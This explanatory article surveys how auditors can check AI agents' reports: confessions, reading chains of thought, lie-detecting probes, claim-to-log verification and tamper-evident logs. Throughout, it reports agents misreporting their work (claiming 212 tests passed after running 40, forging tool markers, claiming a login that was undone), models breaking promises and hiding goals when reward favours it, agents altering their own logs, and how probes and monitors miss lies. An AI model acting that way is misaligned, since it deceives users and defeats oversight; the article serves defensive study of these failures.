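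In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it cannot finish without that tool. The late snapshot broke its promise in 87% of runs when its documents described a grader that rewards completion, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports about 300 runs per figure, so chance can't explain the difference between the two gaps.

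The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the change "from 9% to 87%" should not be read as a model learning to lie. Learning that the grader rewarded completion left the rate roughly where it was, and learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model keep its word. The experiment shows that the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on what it thought earned reward, and that this dependence grew during training. It does not measure how often any released model lies. Breaking a promise is also different from writing a false report, though the same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

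A model that tracks its grader closely should confess honestly for as long as it believes that honest confessions earn reward and bring no penalty elsewhere. But an auditor would be relying on that belief, which might well change if a customer or a regulator were asking and the answer had consequences. A direct test would give the two sets of documents to a confession-trained model and check whether its rate of admissions changed.

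### Reading the chain of thought

The same model writes the chain of thought and the final report, but for different purposes. The user often never sees the raw chain of thought, and if the developer does not reward or punish its contents, there is little pressure on the model to make it look good. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In a post that OpenAI reviewed before publication, METR counted the visibility of these habits in favour of OpenAI's practices, including its decision not to train against the chain of thought.

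The agent's written reasoning is most useful to an auditor for telling a lie from an error. If its reasoning in the 212-test session included "only 40 ran, but the user wants to hear that everything passes", the auditor would have good evidence that the agent knew its report was false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports similar reasoning from a model trained to believe that the user was female and to deny having any such belief. When asked directly, the model reasoned that it knew the user's gender and should deny it, then told the user it had no information.

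Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer, and monitorable if someone reading it can catch misbehaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats faithfulness as the link between the model's computation and its written reasoning, and monitorability as the link between that reasoning and the monitor. An agent's actions add a further link, and each link can fail separately. For example, a monitor can receive a faithful text that is too long or cryptic to use, or a readable one that omits the real reason.

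Studies have mostly found that faithfulness depends on the circumstances. One example is *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026). *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) finds that the reasoning and the answer can diverge in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Højmark and colleagues report that, on tests for reward-seeking, two of the o3 snapshots reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but took actions aimed at pleasing it in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions came without explicit reasoning about the grader.

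Cooney and colleagues also had a second model read the chains of thought of thirteen models they had trained to lie about a hidden habit. The second model detected lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, the best result of any detector they tried. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector labels correctly, and guessing scores 0.5. However, the researchers had kept only the runs in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning, so they acknowledge that a detector that reads the reasoning was bound to do well.

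Auditors often have hardly any reasoning to read. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied included any recorded thinking, and the median length of that thinking was 40 characters, which suggests that the tools had stored summaries. An outside auditor normally needs the developer's help to get the full text, and METR had this help for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. If the reward depends on what the reasoning contains, training can teach a model to leave out incriminating material. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have accidentally let this happen in several frontier training runs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and that auditors need techniques that do not rely on it. METR had warned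 in June that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer visible problems, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. This concern largely does not apply to Astra's better results on the missing-search-tool test, which compares the final message with a known fact. A drop in alerts from a monitor that reads the reasoning is harder to interpret.

### Probes that look for lies inside the model

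A probe is a small classifier that works from a language model's activations rather than from what the model writes. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers train the probe to distinguish the activations for statements the model takes to be true from those for statements it takes to be false. They can then run the probe on new statements.

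Results for lie detectors looked poor in June 2026. Cooney and colleagues tested two kinds of probe and a classifier that uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to unrelated questions. When a prompt told the model to lie, the three detectors reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. On models trained to lie, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. They also re-examined an earlier probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold, and the corrected detection rate was 73.2%.

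Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results in October, after training larger probes on 152,980 labelled conversations. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the end of a conversation and then write the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The probe scores the model's activations for each reply. The verdict is the difference between the two scores, so it does not depend on which answer the model would have given.

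They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, so guessing would score 50%. On one model that denied having a hidden goal, the probe reached 99.7%. Across eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, it scored above 90% on five, 81% and 83% on two, and 63% on the last. The probes in the June study had averaged about 75% on such models, so this is progress, though the two teams' tests were not identical.

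The researchers also measured how strongly each model leaned towards admitting or denying when it answered the follow-up question. This measure had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight models, against 90.8% for the probe. Even if a model nearly always answers "no", the probability it gives to "yes" can be about as informative as a probe, but a user who sees only the answer doesn't have that information.

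The failures matter more to an auditor than the averages. The researchers trained the model behind the 99.7% score with a hidden goal of promoting a particular cloud provider when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, and trained it to behave normally for free-tier users. When they asked about the goal in the free-tier setting, the probe caught 2% of the denials that would have been lies in the enterprise setting, so an auditor who tested only the free tier would have cleared the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense did not believe it had the goal there.

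Probes can also rate lies as more honest than truths. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an average score of 0.376 across four models on topics outside the probe's training, where guessing would score 0.5 and a lower score means the probe tended to make this error. The models had undergone reinforcement learning that never targeted the probe. In the paper's own experiments, probes trained on both obedient and deceptive contexts scored a perfect 1.000 at the model's final layer, while probes trained only on obedient contexts scored near zero. The information was still in the model, but the narrower probes ranked lies above truths. An auditor who doesn't know how a model came to lie can't easily tell which case applies.

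False alarms are a problem even when a probe works. At its best, the October probe caught 94% of the false denials with a false-alarm rate of 2%. In 1,000 statements of which 20 were lies, a probe this good would catch about 19 lies and also flag about 20 honest statements. About half of its flags would be wrong, though they would still be quite useful for choosing which statements to examine.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also designed their probes to detect only statements that the model believes to be false, not misleading statements that are true. "Fixed the bug, tests pass" could therefore go undetected if the agent believes it is true of the 40 tests. Probes cannot catch a false report that the agent believes because it has lost track of what it did. Running a probe requires the model's activations, which companies with closed models do not normally share.

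### How an auditor can use a self-report

Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors, which apply equally to confessions and chains of thought. The weak hope is that a detector can serve as one of several auditing tools, which requires only a moderate signal. The strong hope is that it could support a claim such as "with at least 95% probability, this model does not believe it has this goal". In June they judged the strong hope well out of reach. The better probes of October bring it closer in some settings, but a probe that fails when the system prompt changes cannot support such a claim.

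The weak hope is realistic for final reports. If the agent admits that it ran only 40 tests, the auditor can open the test entry and confirm it, and a false admission wastes only the time spent checking. Because how often agents confess depends on the question, an auditor should ask about each statement separately, including which command or file supports it. The auditor can also use a flag from a probe or a doubtful passage in the reasoning to choose which statements to check first.

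If the agent admits nothing and the probe flags nothing, the auditor still needs to know *m*, the share of false reports that such questioning fails to catch. OpenAI and the other researchers could estimate *m* in their tests because they had built the tasks or the models, which gave them independent evidence of what was true. To estimate it for an agent's ordinary work, someone would first have to find out which of its reports were false without relying on the agent's answers.

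## How can an interface tie each statement to a record?

An auditor who can't rely on the agent's answers can still compare its report with the log, one statement at a time. Software can do much of this before the user reads the report, and several research teams built systems for it in 2026. The software splits the report into single claims, decides what kind of evidence each claim needs, finds the log entry that should provide it, and tests whether that entry is enough. It then searches the log for failures that the report leaves out.

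### From a sentence to a verdict

"I fixed the bug" makes at least two claims: that the agent changed the code, and that the change fixed the bug. An edit in the log supports only the first. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, have a language model split the agent's account into claims before any check runs, so that the results can't influence which claims it lists. How the software interprets each claim matters just as much. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, ran a checker called SAURON on 2,586 requirements that people had already judged. It disagreed with them on 65, and 62 of those disagreements were about how to read the requirement rather than what the evidence showed.

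*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) sorts claims by how the agent could know them, and each category needs different evidence. The categories come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. "Alice sent you three emails" repeats a tool's output, so software can compare the number with the record. "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference, so software can only confirm that the emails behind it exist. "No emails matched" needs a record of a search that returned nothing, and a statement credited to a website needs a record that the agent fetched the page. The system flags anything else as ungrounded. However, the model labels its own claims, and Basu acknowledges that a dishonest model could label every inference as tool output. Using separate software to label the claims would be safer.

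The interface must then find the entry for each claim. Sanayei and colleagues require every claim to include a precise location, such as the name of a stored field. SAURON itself fetches the content from that location and rejects the claim if it finds nothing there. In one of their examples, the claim that an agent emailed a report fails this check.

A genuine citation can still come from the wrong session, as when yesterday's full test run is attached to today's claim. To prevent this, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, compute a single hash over the exact characters of the answer that make the claim, the passage that should support it, the version of the source, and the sequence of actions that led to the answer. When they moved claims between valid records, a citation plus a separate log detected 18% of the swaps, and the jointly hashed record detected 99%.

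A correct link does not show that the entry supports the claim. The simplest support rule that Hu and colleagues tried accepts a passage if it contains at least half of the claim's distinct words. It accepted all 16 claims they had designed to fool it. A rule like this could accept a record of 40 passing tests as support for a claim that 212 tests passed. SAURON compares exact values mechanically. For claims that need interpretation, it makes a separate call to a model that receives only the claim and the cited content, so the earlier investigation can't affect the answer.

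Sun, Chen and colleagues add a critic, a model that tries to describe a situation in which every planned check passes but the claim is false. Such a situation is easy to describe for the claim "I fixed the bug". The agent could have edited a file and passed 40 tests, none of which touches the bug. The system then has to add a check, such as reproducing the bug, or leave the claim unverified. The critic also looks for situations in which the claim is true but a check fails, because such a check would mark an honest report as false.

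Some claims rest on others. Sun, Chen and colleagues rank their verdicts from refuted, through unverified and partial, to verified, and give each intermediate claim *c* the verdict

*v*(*c*) = min(*v*₀(*c*), min *v*(*c′*)),

where *v*₀(*c*) is the verdict from the claim's own checks and *c′* runs over the claims it depends on. "The fix is safe because all tests pass" can therefore do no better than "all tests pass". They exempt the final outcome from this rule, since a correct program can come with a bad argument. That suits a system for choosing the best program. An auditor of reports should still show the user the bad argument, because the user may have relied on it.

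Checking a report's statements against records cannot find what the report omits, so the software also has to start from the log. Basu's system can list the tool calls that no claim cites, but the list will be very long if reports mention only one action in eleven, as in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. An interface could put failed calls, skipped checks and edits outside the requested files at the top.

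Choices that a user might object to are harder to find, because nothing in the log marks them as failures. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use ordinary code to group log entries into units of demand, action and response. A model then reads the groups and flags choices for review. They tested this on 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user gave feedback on the agent's work. Seven of the eight models scored higher on all three measures with the grouped log than with the original. But no score exceeded 0.61 out of 1, so a user couldn't assume that an unflagged session contained nothing to object to.

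The five steps give the results below for the 212-test session. "Unsupported" means that the software found no entry sufficient to establish the claim, which is a weaker result than finding an entry that refutes it.

| Claim | Kind | Entry found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the code | action | an edit to one file | supported |
| The bug is gone | result | 40 passing tests, none known to reproduce the bug | unsupported |
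| The agent ran all 212 tests | action | one run, filtered to 40 | contradicted |
| All 212 tests pass | result | 40 passes | unsupported |
| The agent checked the sample file | verification | none | unsupported |
| The agent handed an email for Dana to the mail system | action | a call answered "queued" | supported |
| Dana has the email | result | none | unsupported |
| *Not in the report* | failure to disclose | a filter that excluded 172 tests | omitted |

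As before, the log must be complete for the missing sample file entry to contradict the claim and for the verdict on the 212 tests to hold.

### True entries and false conclusions

In one developer's tests, a browser agent had to log in to a website. It typed the username and password and clicked the Login button. The page then showed a "Logout" link, which the agent correctly took as a sign of success. The agent then clicked that link, which logged it out. In its final report, it still claimed success, writing, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

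The page did show a Login link by then, so the observation was accurate, but the conclusion was false. Matching claims to log entries would not necessarily catch this, because the log contains both the page with the Login link and a successful login one step earlier. The developer's software caught the failure because it inspected the page after the agent had stopped, using a test of success that the developer had set before the run and hidden from the agent.

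Sun, Chen and colleagues build this difference into their rules. "Record" evidence comes from the logged tool calls, and "world" evidence comes from checking the delivered files or machine. Record evidence can't pass or fail a check that calls for world evidence. If only record evidence supports the final outcome, the verdict is "unverified".

World evidence can't replace the log, though, because many actions leave no trace. A test run may change nothing on the machine, so only the log can show that it took place. When Sanayei and colleagues removed SAURON's access to the log but let it keep the final state, its F1 score fell by 0.15, more than when they disabled any other part.

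An agent can also change what a check measures. Suppose the agent in the 212-test session had rewritten a failing test to accept the wrong answer and then run the whole suite. "Ran all 212 tests, all pass" would be true, and a fresh run of the same suite would confirm it. A checker would need the tests as they stood before the session, or some other standard that the agent couldn't have edited. Sun, Chen and colleagues derive the requirements for the final outcome from the task description and basic information about the starting files. The component that does this never receives the agent's work or its report, so the agent can't narrow the goal to "the provided tests pass".

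An interface could also list every edited test file next to the test result. Such an edit doesn't prove cheating, because new behaviour requested by a user often needs new tests. Unedited tests can also miss many faults. Sun, Yan and colleagues made 500 program changes that broke documented behaviour but still passed the existing tests. In one example, a scoring program accepts answers with a similar meaning, although its documentation requires an exact match.

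The email to Dana presents a different difficulty. Sanayei and colleagues simulated a similar case, which they call a silent write failure, where the agent acts but the state does not change. They scored each checker by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. SAURON scored a perfect 1.00 by comparing the log with the final state. Two other checkers with the full log scored −0.10 and −0.20, so they flagged a larger share of sound sessions than of faulty ones.

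SAURON could inspect everything in that simulated environment. In ordinary use, Dana's mailbox is on a server that the user's software can't access, so the interface should print only "queued".

An interface can at least make sure that the agent notices when a tool's result is not what was expected. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes an interface that compares the result with a condition set in advance. If the result violates the condition, the interface passes the agent the raw result and a record of the expected and observed values. For the mail tool, the record might give "sent" as the expected status and "queued" as the observed one. This is a much stronger signal of failure than the bare error messages in the tests by Guo and colleagues, and it leaves an entry for an auditor, but only if someone thought of the condition beforehand.

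### Why markers in the model's text fail

A developer might try to solve the problem by adding a standard line to the conversation whenever a tool runs. TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*, by the founder of an AI development company, describes one such system. Its harness compressed old turns into summaries to save space. In long sessions, the model began to report actions it had not taken. For example, it announced that it had closed issue #377 in a bug tracker when it had called no tool and the issue was still open.

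The developers suspected that the summaries blurred the difference between actions the model had taken and actions it had only described, so they added a text marker to each summarised turn listing the tools that had run. After many turns, the model started writing the markers itself without calling any tools. The harness then compressed these false turns along with the genuine ones, which gave the model more examples to copy.

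This could happen without retraining because language models continue the patterns in their context, and here the pattern was that a finished task ends with a marker. This is one founder's account, with no rates and no independent check, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require any wish to deceive. A more elaborate marker would probably have failed too, because a model can copy any text format it sees often enough.

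The signal therefore has to come through a channel that the model cannot write to. The harness already handles tool calls separately from ordinary text, so the interface can draw its status display from the harness's record and ignore anything in the model's text that looks like a status display. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes a wrapper that sits between the model and its tools and issues a record for each call. In Basu's harness, each record also carries a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The model can cite a record's identifier, but it can't make a valid record without the key, which it doesn't have.

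On a benchmark of synthetic responses with planted errors, Basu's system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened. Looking up an invented call should always expose it, so the system presumably missed the other 5.8% because it failed to recognise or match those claims.

A separate channel can still show a false result, because an agent that runs commands can choose what they print. If it runs a command that only prints "212 passed", the harness will correctly record that output, and a status display that searches for those words will show a full pass. GPT-5.6 Sol's script for the equation would have misled a display in the same way. An interface should therefore show the command along with its output. For important checks, the harness should start the run itself.

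### Comparing the designs

Developers can combine the designs in this table, since each one stops a different kind of misreport.

| Design | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code writes the action summary from the log | invented actions and wrong counts in the summary | whether the actions achieved their purpose; anything missing from the log |
| Each statement links to its entry | claims with no entry, if the interface shows that the link is missing | entries that don't establish the claim; omissions |
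| The harness blocks "done" unless a matching call succeeded | invented actions, such as closing issue #377 | calls that did too little, or whose effect the agent later undid |
| Separate software runs fresh checks | false claims about the current state, including silent failures | false accounts of how the agent worked; places the checker can't reach |
| The interface shows model text and recorded facts in different places | imitated status markers | false statements that the reader doesn't compare with the record |

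There is no common test for ranking them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence in agents, found no benchmark that evaluates the complete chain from sources and actions to the final answer.

A summary written by code would be the easiest of these to add. For the 212-test session it might read "1 file edited; 40 of 212 tests run, 40 passed; email to Dana queued". The difficulty in longer sessions is deciding what to include. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 sessions of web agents and found that only a quarter of the steps were needed to trace or verify the answer. The rest were steps such as loading home pages, scrolling and failed attempts. The paper's system uses a language model to pick out relevant pages, and it found 86% of those that human annotators had chosen. A summary that relied on this selection would leave out about one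 relevant page in seven, so code should at least list the failures and the counts without using a model.

The most developed prototype for linking statements to records is LEDGER (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), which works with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Codex has hooks, which let other software record events as they happen. LEDGER uses ordinary code to copy these records and a model to draw links between claims, actions, files and checks. In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a function to a software library and tested it, then noticed that it had not handled missing inputs, patched the code and tested again. The agent's final status mentioned a single passing run, but with LEDGER a reviewer could see which run had tested which behaviour.

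A model draws the links, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can get them wrong, so the interface keeps the original records available. The hooks may also miss some tool use, so the system treats the copied transcript as the more complete source.

A link to a web page also doesn't show whether the agent opened the page, only where a user could check the claim. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured the share of links in research agents' reports that the agents had opened. It was 0.2% to 2.3% for Opus 5.5, depending on the dataset, and 16% to 30% for Sol. The agents mostly cited pages from search results without opening them. An interface could label each link "opened" or "seen in search results only", because the harness has that information.

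How well blocking works depends on how closely the harness matches the call to the claim. A rule that requires any successful test run would accept the run of 40. A similarly loose rule would have passed the browser agent, because it had logged in before it logged out. In Basu's strictest setting, meant for uses such as financial trading, the system blocks a response if any of its claims contradicts the records. The standard setting only warns the user. If a gate is strict, an agent might learn to make a call just to get past it.

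Fresh checks are slower and more expensive than the other designs. SAURON took about 30 seconds and $0.21 per case in its fault tests, while Hu and colleagues could verify the links in a record in under a millisecond. A sensible interface would check the links in every report and run fresh checks only on claims the user is about to act on. Some checks also have side effects, so software can safely rerun a test suite but shouldn't resend Dana's email to find out whether the mail system works.

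Shipped products mostly provide the evidence and leave users to match it to each statement. Zhang and colleagues describe how Google's Gemini shows its source links in the text or in a side panel. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that after a model in limited internal use got around restrictions on what it could do, the company made it easier for users to inspect the model's long sessions and view the actions it took.

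### Do people open the evidence?

In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 57.9% of software practitioners wanted persistent information or audit logs from their agents. In chatbots and search, people check sources much less than this suggests. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that, among the chatbots it studied, ChatGPT had the highest rates of reference use, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Users were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway. For Google searches in March 2025, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written overview. People may check agents' reports more often, because accepting a code change has higher stakes than looking up a fact.

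A link may even do harm if the user doesn't open it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier research in which adding sources made people more confident in their answers and appeared to make the AI's response more credible. People who checked the sources got better at judging when to rely on the AI, but they still relied on it too much.

People seem much more likely to open source documents when these are inside the page where they are working. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), which placed them there, about two-thirds of participants opened every document, compared with the 10% to 28% who had clicked on external links in earlier studies. However, the participants' task was to check facts, so they had a stronger reason to look than most users do.

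Studies with agents are few and small. HANSEL rebuilds the web pages an agent relied on with the same filters, search terms and scroll position, which an ordinary link may not preserve. If an agent searched for flats in the wrong place, the user can see this and correct the location on the page. Zhang and colleagues tested it with 14 people, who finished tasks faster and with less effort. That comparison covers only the tasks people completed correctly, so it doesn't show whether they caught more false answers.

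People's accounts of their own checking don't help much either. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 69% of the 16 participants said they double-check an AI's calculations by hand, which seems inconsistent with the click rates. It would be safer to design for users who open nothing. In the 212-test session, that means printing "40 of 212 tests run" beside the agent's claim, where users can see it without clicking.

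## How can a log be made so that later changes show?

Comparing an agent's report with its log is only useful if the log is genuine. If the agent or the company running it can rewrite the entries, either one can make the log match a false report. Operating systems have long had ways to prevent this. Linux, for example, can mark a file so that programs can add lines but can't change existing ones. But most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). In a 2026 preprint, Jeremy Qin, David Schmotz and colleagues found that most of the agents they tested could alter their own traces.

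Careful readers often miss such changes. Dai and colleagues copied 115 session records and altered one detail in each copy, such as changing a failing test to a passing one. The best of their three AI readers flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. An auditor therefore needs a log that can be checked for changes by calculation. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a cybersecurity centre at the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents.

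A log is tamper-evident if an auditor can detect later changes to it. In *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, which proposes a format for agents' records, Sahu (2026) warns developers not to confuse tamper-evident logs with tamper-proof logs, which nobody could change.

### Hash chains

Storing a hash next to each log entry achieves little, because someone who edits the entry can replace its hash too. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous hash in each calculation. If *xᵢ* is the content of entry *i*, its hash is

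*hᵢ* = H(*xᵢ* ‖ *hᵢ₋₁*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so *h*₀ is a fixed value, such as a string of zeros.

The table shows what happens if someone edits the second of three entries from the 212-test session. The hashes are invented and shortened to two characters. Real ones usually have 64.

| Entry | Original content | Stored hash | Content after the edit | Recomputed hash |
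|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one file edited | 3f | unchanged | 3f |
| 2 | 40 of 212 tests run | 9a | 212 of 212 tests run | c4 |
| 3 | email to Dana queued | 51 | unchanged | e8 |

A checker that recomputes the hashes in order finds a mismatch at entry 2. The editor can replace 9a with c4, but entry 3 then fails the check, because the harness calculated its hash from 9a. If the editor also replaces 51 with e8, the chain is consistent again. The edit then shows only if someone has kept the old final hash, 51, where the editor can't change it.

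If each entry is signed, someone who edits the log also needs the signing key to hide the change. In Sahu's example, someone changes the user's name in the first of two signed entries from "alice" to "mallory". The first entry's signature then fails, and its hash no longer matches the one recorded in the second entry.

Hashes can also raise false alarms. If software saves the same entry with its fields in a different order, the hash changes even though the meaning does not. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this by converting every entry to a standard sequence of bytes before hashing it. Sahu instead hashes the previous line exactly as the software stored it.

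A log that shows later changes takes little time or storage to keep. In tests on mostly synthetic workloads, the full system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues took a median of 48 microseconds to record an action and 512 bytes to store it, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Yet only three of the sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keep even an append-only log, and only one of those adds a checksum.

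### Keys that change with every entry

Signatures give no protection against an intruder who steals the signing key. In 1998 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a way to protect the entries written before a break-in. In simplified form, the logging machine starts with a secret key *A*₁ and gives a copy to a separate, trusted machine. It uses the key to calculate an authentication code for the first entry, then replaces the key with its hash and deletes the old one:

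*Aᵢ₊₁* = H(*Aᵢ*).

An intruder who breaks in just before the third entry finds *A*₃. From this the intruder can calculate *A*₄ and every later key, but not *A*₂, because hashes can't be run backwards. If the intruder changes "40 tests" to "212 tests" in entry 2, the altered entry won't have a valid code. The trusted machine can detect the change because it can calculate every key from *A*₁.

The method is useful when an agent gains control of the logging software partway through a session. Entries logged before that point remain protected, including any that record the early steps of the break-in. But the agent can forge any entry from then on, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for their system. An operator who has kept *A*₁ can also forge entries, even though the keys change, because all the other keys can be computed from it.

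### Merkle trees

To check an early entry in a hash chain against the latest hash, an auditor has to recalculate every hash in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 how to use such trees for tamper-evident logs. Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, also uses them.

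Suppose a log has four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The software hashes the first two together and the last two together, then hashes the results to get a single value, the root:

*r*₄ = H(H(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ H(*c* ‖ *d*)).

An auditor with the root can check the third entry using only *d* and H(*a* ‖ *b*). The auditor hashes the entry to get *c*, combines it with *d*, combines the result with H(*a* ‖ *b*), and compares the answer with the root. The two hashes that the operator supplies are called an inclusion proof. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

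A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since the auditor last saw its root. Suppose the log now has eight entries, and *s* is the combined hash of the four new ones. The new root should be

*r*₈ = H(*r*₄ ‖ *s*).

The auditor already has *r*₄, so the operator only has to supply *s*. If the operator has changed one of the first four entries, it cannot practically find an *s* that connects the old root to the new one. For most pairs of old and new log sizes, the operator must supply more than one hash, but the proofs remain short.

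The software has to hash log entries and pairs of hashes differently. Otherwise someone could present a pair of hashes as a log entry. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) follows Certificate Transparency and puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair before hashing them.

Short proofs also let an operator disclose part of a log. In the system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive the keys to decrypt just those three entries, with proofs that the entries belong to the log. This works for claims that something happened, but to check a claim such as "the agent never opened the sample file", the auditor would need to see all the entries.

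### What an operator can still do

If the operator keeps both the log and the signing key and has shown neither the log nor its hashes to anyone, it can change the log, recalculate every hash and sign every entry again. Dembowski (2026) proposes another format, in *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents*, that is meant to stop agents and their operators from changing the record undetected. But Dembowski acknowledges in the section on security that anyone with the signing key and access to the file can rewrite the whole chain, so the basic format doesn't achieve this aim without outside help.

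An operator can also keep two versions of a log, which engineers call a split view. A customer might receive a log that records a run of 212 tests, while an investigator receives one that records a run of 40. Each version has correct hashes and signatures, so neither reader can detect the problem alone.

The operator can also delete entries from the end of the log. In the 212-test session, deleting the third entry would leave a valid chain of two, with no sign that the agent had called the email tool. Sahu notes that such a deletion can't be detected from the remaining records.

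Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic actions in several ways, trying each at ten positions, including the last two entries. The table shows how often their software detected the tampering as they added protections.

| Change | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
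| Swap the order of entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages depend on the design and on which entries were edited. The chain missed one edit in ten because that edit was to the last entry, which has no later entry to expose the change. The tree caught this edit because the software had already stored hashes of the finished batch. An attacker who could also replace those hashes would escape detection by both the chain and the tree. Publishing the roots prevents this, provided that the attacker can't change the published copy.

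### Handing over a hash in time

Each remedy involves giving a hash of the log to someone outside the operator's control before the operator has a reason to change the log. For a final report, a good time would be just before the harness shows the report to the user. If someone later questioned the report, the operator could not then alter the log to match it without the change showing.

In the simplest version, the operator sends a hash to an outside timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. This proves that the hash existed by that time, whereas an ordinary log entry only records the time on the operator's clock. Sahu also suggests signing a short statement that identifies the log and gives its number of entries and latest hash. If an outside party timestamps or countersigns this statement, any later removal of those entries from the end of the log will be detectable.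 But timestamps alone don't prevent split views, because an operator can have two versions of the log stamped.

Independent witnesses can prevent this. The operator signs each new root together with the size of the log, and the result is called a tree head. A witness remembers the last tree head it saw, asks for a consistency proof, and adds its signature only if the new log extends the old one. If users accept only tree heads signed by most of an agreed group of witnesses, an operator can't maintain two versions unless some witnesses sign both. Dembowski suggests a simpler arrangement: a separate service signs every record along with the agent, so rewriting a record would require both keys.

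An operator can also publish the tree heads where everyone sees the same list. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Their software groups actions into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and combines its root with the value from the previous batch:

*Rₜ* = H(*Mₜ* ‖ *Rₜ₋₁*),

where *Mₜ* is the root of batch *t*. It publishes *Rₜ*, so a missing batch leaves a gap that an auditor can see, and the actions themselves remain private. With batches of 100, they estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 actions on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These figures depend on assumed fees and exchange rates.

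Batch size matters because an attacker can still change records that the software has not yet published. At one action per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of records exposed. Batches of ten reduce this to ten seconds and raise the lower estimate to $22.95. An operator could also delay publication deliberately, so someone has to watch for missing hashes.

The case for a blockchain is that two organisations in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. The organisations still need a reliable way to know which account belongs to the operator, and somebody has to preserve the log, because its contents can't be recovered from a hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge both points. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and expect a timestamping service or a shared public log to be cheaper and simpler for parties who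 have already agreed on an auditor, but they did not test these alternatives against their own system. A company that wants to check its own agents' reports probably has little need for a blockchain.

A log can also mislead if the operator has selected it from several. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, describe the same problem in research, where an author can run an experiment many times and report only the best result. Their software registers every run with an outside service when the run ends, even if it failed. An operator could register every agent session in the same way. An operator who repeated the 212-test session until the log looked good could not then pass off the last attempt as the only one. But the method can't count runs made entirely outside the software.

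### An internet standard for transparency services

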